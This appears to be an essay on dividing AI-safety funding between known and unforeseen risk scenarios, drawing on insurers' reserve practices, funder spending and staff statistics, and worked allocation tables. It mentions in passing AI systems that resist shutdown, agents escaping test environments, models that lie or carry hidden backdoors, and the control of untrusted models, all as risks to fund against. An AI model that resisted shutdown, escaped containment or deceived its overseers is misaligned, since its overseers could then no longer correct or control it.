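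The 1-in-200 standard should not apply to AI risk at all. A 0.5% yearly chance of failure is tolerable for an insurer because its customers can go elsewhere, but the same chance of everyone dying amounts to about 40 million expected deaths a year. Reverse stress tests are easy to adapt, because an AI laboratory only has to change the definition of failure from its own bankruptcy to serious harm to the public.

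Economists who start from public welfare arrive at very different budgets from insurers. Stanford GSB (2026) describes a calculation by the economist Chad Jones, who ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about how large the existential risk from AI is, how soon it might arrive and how well spending would reduce it. The best level of spending averaged slightly more than 8% of GDP. In the United States, with a GDP of about $30 trillion, that would be $2.4 trillion a year, or thousands of times the value of the proposed AI bonds.

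The average depends on Jones's assumptions, and nobody knows which of them are right. In about a third of the simulations, the best amount to spend was zero, either because the risk was negligible or because spending would not have reduced it. A safety funder has to consider whether spending would reduce the risk, but an insurer can ignore this when setting a price, because its premiums cover flood damage whether or not anyone could have prevented it.

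## A worked division of safety effort

Thirteen philanthropic funders expect to give about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026, up from roughly $570 million in 2025. These totals are sums of the entries in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), many of which are best guesses from public information. Some money is counted twice because a few of the funders give to one another. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), accounts for about $1 billion, or 54%. The totals leave out what governments and AI companies spend on their own safety staff.

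The money is much harder to break down by scenario, because most funders publish their grants by recipient or programme. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a single figure for technical research, security and training new people, which rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. It reports biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million for the first part of 2026, though some of that would also help against pandemics unrelated to AI. For comparison, a joint call from Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of many agents acting together.

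*A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) instead sorts individual grants by research direction. Of the $764 million it could itemise since 2005, about $326 million went to field-building, such as fellowships and training, which doesn't belong to any one scenario. The data must be very incomplete, since Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than $764 million this year.

Counts of staff have a similar problem. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that 500 people worked full-time on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, and 604 on technical safety. Adding up its entries for technical organisations gives:

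| Organisation's main work | Full-time staff | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed technical research | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability (studying a model's inner workings) | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of language models | 82 | 14% |
| Everything else | 110 | 18% |

"Everything else" includes 11 people working on how several AI agents behave together and two on the risk of society getting locked into a bad state. The count puts each organisation in a single category, so all 40 of Anthropic's safety staff appear under interpretability. One reader noticed that the estimates for past years keep rising and suggested that the current total might be 50–100% too low. Most of the categories are methods, so an interpretability researcher's work might help with a model that lies, a hidden backdoor or a problem nobody has thought of.

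*How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the closest thing to a count of people by scenario. It estimates that about 1,000 people work on alignment and control, only tens on the use of AI to concentrate power, and a handful on how to treat AI systems that might be conscious.

Counts of research papers don't settle the question either. *Brainrot* classed about 12% of papers at leading AI conferences in 2025 as safety research, with "information hazards" the largest topic. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) put the share at 6.4%. The two papers cover many of the same conferences, so much of the difference probably comes from what each counted as safety. The evidence suggests that obscure scenarios get a small share of the effort, but the size of that share is unknown.

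### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Coefficient Giving devised a common rule for comparing problems, which weighs how important a problem is, how few people already work on it and how much difference more work would make. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns the rule into numbers. Leaving out some refinements, it comes to

benefit of an extra dollar ≈ importance × tractability ÷ current spending

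Importance is the benefit of solving the whole problem. Tractability is the fraction of the problem that doubling current spending would solve. Suppose solving a problem would be worth $100 billion, and doubling its $10 million budget would solve 1% of it. The extra $10 million would then buy $1 billion of benefit, or $100 per dollar. If the budget were already $1 billion, and doubling it would still solve 1% of the problem, the extra spending would return only $1 per dollar.

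An unmodelled scenario usually does well on neglectedness, but its importance and tractability are hard to estimate. If an expert can't say whether doubling the effort would solve 0.01% of the problem or 10%, uncertainty about tractability alone makes the answer vary a thousandfold. Gradual loss of human influence is one example. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* finds it unclear what would help, and suggests research to understand the problem as the best first step. One proposal it lists is to develop measures of how much influence people and AI systems each have over the economy, culture and politics.

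80,000 Hours warns that neglect is a good sign only when other people have bad reasons for staying away. Some may have avoided working on gradual loss of influence because they looked at it and found nothing useful to do. But if nobody has tried, the problem could be easier than it looks.

### Dividing a budget of 100

The rule ranks the next dollar, while a funder has to divide a whole budget. Suppose it has 100 units of effort and two modelled scenarios, with everything unmodelled forming a third group. The harm it prevents is

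3√x₁ + 2√x₂ + r√x₃

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the units spent on each. The weights 3, 2 and r combine importance and tractability, and nobody knows r. The square roots mean that each extra unit helps less than the one before, so four times the effort prevents only twice the harm.

An extra unit spent on a scenario with weight w prevents about w/(2√x) of harm. In the best division, this amount is the same for every scenario, since otherwise the funder could prevent more harm by moving a unit from one to another. So √x is proportional to w, and x is proportional to w². A funder that ignores r divides its budget 9 to 4 to 0, or 69, 31 and 0. One that plans for r = 2 divides it 9 to 4 to 4, or 53, 23.5 and 23.5.

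If the funder knew r, it could prevent 10√(13 + r²) of harm. The table shows how far each plan falls short of that, including a plan that reserves only 10 units and divides the rest 9 to 4.

| True r | Harm prevented by the best plan | Shortfall with no reserve | Shortfall with a reserve of 10 | Shortfall with a reserve of 23.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.1 | 0% | 5% | 13% |
| 1 | 37.4 | 4% | 0.1% | 3% |
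| 2 | 41.2 | 13% | 2% | 0% |
| 4 | 53.9 | 33% | 13% | 5% |

Ignoring the remainder is the best plan if its weight, r, is zero, but a poor one if r is 4. Planning for r = 2 never loses more than about 13% in these cases. The reserve of 10 has about the same worst case and loses less if r is zero, so it looks like a reasonable place to start.

The funder doesn't need a good estimate of r to choose between a reserve of 10 and no reserve, because the reserve is better whenever r is above about 0.6, a fifth of the weight of the main scenario. Four obscure scenarios with a weight of 1 each would together give r = 2, so the remainder can matter even if no single scenario in it looks very important.

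But this result depends heavily on the square root. With r = 1, the first unit spent on the remainder prevents 1 unit of harm, and taking it from the modelled scenarios gives up only 0.18. Under a square root, the first small amount of effort on anything prevents far more harm per unit than later effort does, so the best reserve is above zero for any r above zero. If returns didn't diminish, the funder should put all 100 units into the scenario with weight 3 and reserve nothing unless r exceeded 3. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically. In that case the best shares are roughly proportional to the weights themselves, and the remainder would get about 28 units for r = 2. The funder should therefore keep a reserve under either square-root or logarithmic returns, but its size depends on which applies.

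The calculation also assumes that no one else is spending money on the problem. Suppose the whole field spends $1.85 billion, and a funder with $100 million believes that everyone else has put their money into the two modelled scenarios. For r = 2, the remainder should get 23.5% of the total, or about $435 million, so the small funder should spend its entire $100 million there. Coefficient Giving is in a different position because its own choices strongly influence how the field divides its money.

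### When a small effort achieves nothing

Work on unspecified scenarios might achieve nothing until it reaches some minimum size. For instance, a team that has to be ready day and night is not much use with one member. Suppose the minimum is 30 units, and effort at or above that level works as before.

| True r | Shortfall with no reserve | Shortfall with a reserve of 23.5 | Shortfall with a reserve of 30 |
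|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 13% | 16% |
| 1 | 0% | 13% | 1% |
| 2 | 12% | 23% | 0% |
| 4 | 33% | 41% | 3% |

In every row, the reserve of 23.5, which was the best plan for r = 2, is now worse than no reserve, because it takes money from the modelled scenarios and achieves nothing with it. The small reserve of 10 fails for the same reason. The funder should either raise the reserve to 30 or drop it, and raising it is better if r is above about 1.1.

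It is unclear how common such minimums are. 80,000 Hours thinks returns might increase at very small scales within a problem, but it isn't sure, because a small first project can produce useful information. It thinks increasing returns are more likely within organisations. So an investigation team probably needs a minimum size, but a few exploratory research grants probably don't. The minimum also applies to the total from all funders, so three funders with the same budget could each put in 10 units and reach 30 together if they talk to one another first.

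### Work that helps in many scenarios

Investigators and shutdown arrangements can help in many kinds of emergency, so paying for incident response avoids some of the guessing about r.

Suppose each unit of response work does as much good as half a unit of specialised work in each of the three groups. A funder that spends 20 units on response work and divides the other 80 between the modelled scenarios prevents 36.0 units of harm if r = 0, almost the same as with no reserve. If r = 2, the same split prevents 42.4 units, more than any division of specialised work alone could.

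This result depends heavily on the assumption that response work is half as useful as specialised work. If it is only a quarter as useful, 20 units of it prevent 34.2 at r = 0 and 38.7 at r = 2. A plain reserve of 10 also prevents 34.2 at r = 0, but it prevents 40.5 at r = 2. Response work also can't help much where there is no incident to respond to, as with a gradual loss of influence, or where the damage is permanent by the time anyone notices. If the remainder consists mostly of such scenarios, funding response work mainly adds protection against risks the funder already knew about.

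There is some evidence that skilled people can switch between problems. The chief scientist of Redwood Research, which had specialised in controlling untrusted AI models, helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Coefficient Giving has since recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. This one case doesn't show that a biology specialist could have helped with the investigation.

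Funding for general preparedness may have been moving the other way. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which supports work on catastrophic risks, gave about $34 million in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that $29.4 million of it went to AI, $2.6 million to biosecurity and only $161,000 to other global catastrophic risks. The analysis includes a recollection that resilience against all hazards received a larger share in earlier years, but it examined those years in less depth. SFF has since announced a prize of $5–20 million for starting inspections between AI laboratories, aimed at dangers such as agents escaping from a test environment. These inspections are closer to prevention than to response, but the same inspection could reveal several kinds of weakness.

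### A procedure for one funder

A funder with $100 million a year, or $1 million per unit in this example, could combine the insurers' practices in five steps.

The funder starts with a register of gaps, which has a line for every AI failure scenario that its staff, its grantees or outside lists have named. Each line records what the funder spends, what others spend, and what is missing, which might be a probability, an estimate of the damage or any project that would help. Manifund's public database can supply some of the data on others' spending. It tracked $3.5 billion of grants by November 2026 and, according to *Announcing Trace*, lets users break down the money by cause area and marks which amounts are estimates. A serious incident that fits no line is a sign that the register is failing, and so are vague lines. To test for vagueness, the funder can have two people separately match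 last year's incidents to the register, and rewrite the lines if they often disagree.

Next the funder sets aside a reserve, say $10 million, and writes down why it chose that amount. It should set aside more if it finds that other funders spend almost nothing on the remainder, and it should pool the money with theirs if a project only works above a certain size. SFF already does something similar. About 40 people share a budget of roughly $20 million, from which they can approve grants without waiting for the main funding round. But SFF reports that over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received one of these grants, so the money seems mainly to speed up ordinary applications. A reserve has failed if the funder's regular programmes would have made the same grants. Someone from those programmes could check this by judging the reserve's applications without knowing which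 budget they came from.

The reserve can also fail by going unspent. Coefficient Giving names staff time as the main limit on its work. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for its AI teams, projects that a new grantmaker will move more than $30 million in the first year. At that pace, one person would take about four months to grant $10 million, but exploratory grants are usually much smaller. The training organisation BlueDot Impact, for example, made 1,276 grants to give away about $9 million. The funder therefore has to reserve some staff time as well as money.

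The funder then names the two largest scenarios it can find that are not on the register and estimates the damage each could do. It could ask grantees who work directly with AI systems what has nearly gone wrong. This step is failing if the same two scenarios come back every year without a new estimate or a decision, or if both justify projects the funder already wanted to support.

The fourth step is to limit dependence on any one method. The funder might let no more than 40% of its budget rely on the same assumption. Suppose it spends $25 million on training models with human ratings, $15 million on training them with AI ratings and $10 million on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones. Each is below the cap, but all three share the weaknesses that Dung and Mai identified, so the funder has in effect put $50 million into one method. Dung and Mai would also keep some methods in reserve.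 If AI systems began to resist being shut down, for example, developers would benefit from having a different training method ready.

The cap may matter more for testing than for training. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 2,182 safety papers from their titles and abstracts, and found that 94% relied on automated metrics. To check its exposure, the funder can suppose each year that one method has proved worthless, then add up the grants that would lose most of their value. If the total is above $40 million, the cap isn't working. The cap forces money into methods that look worse, so the funder should raise it if those alternatives keep producing nothing.

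Finally, the funder sets a review schedule. A year between reviews is probably too long, because a large funder could spend most of its budget in that time. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. Reviewing every six months, and within a month of any serious incident, would be more sensible.

The funder will never observe r, so the review has to use weaker evidence: how many incidents fell outside the register, how many reserve grants led to a scenario that someone can now study, and whether other funders have entered the area. Before each review, staff should write down which results would make them raise or cut the reserve. If one of those results has occurred and the shares are still the same after the review date, the review has failed.
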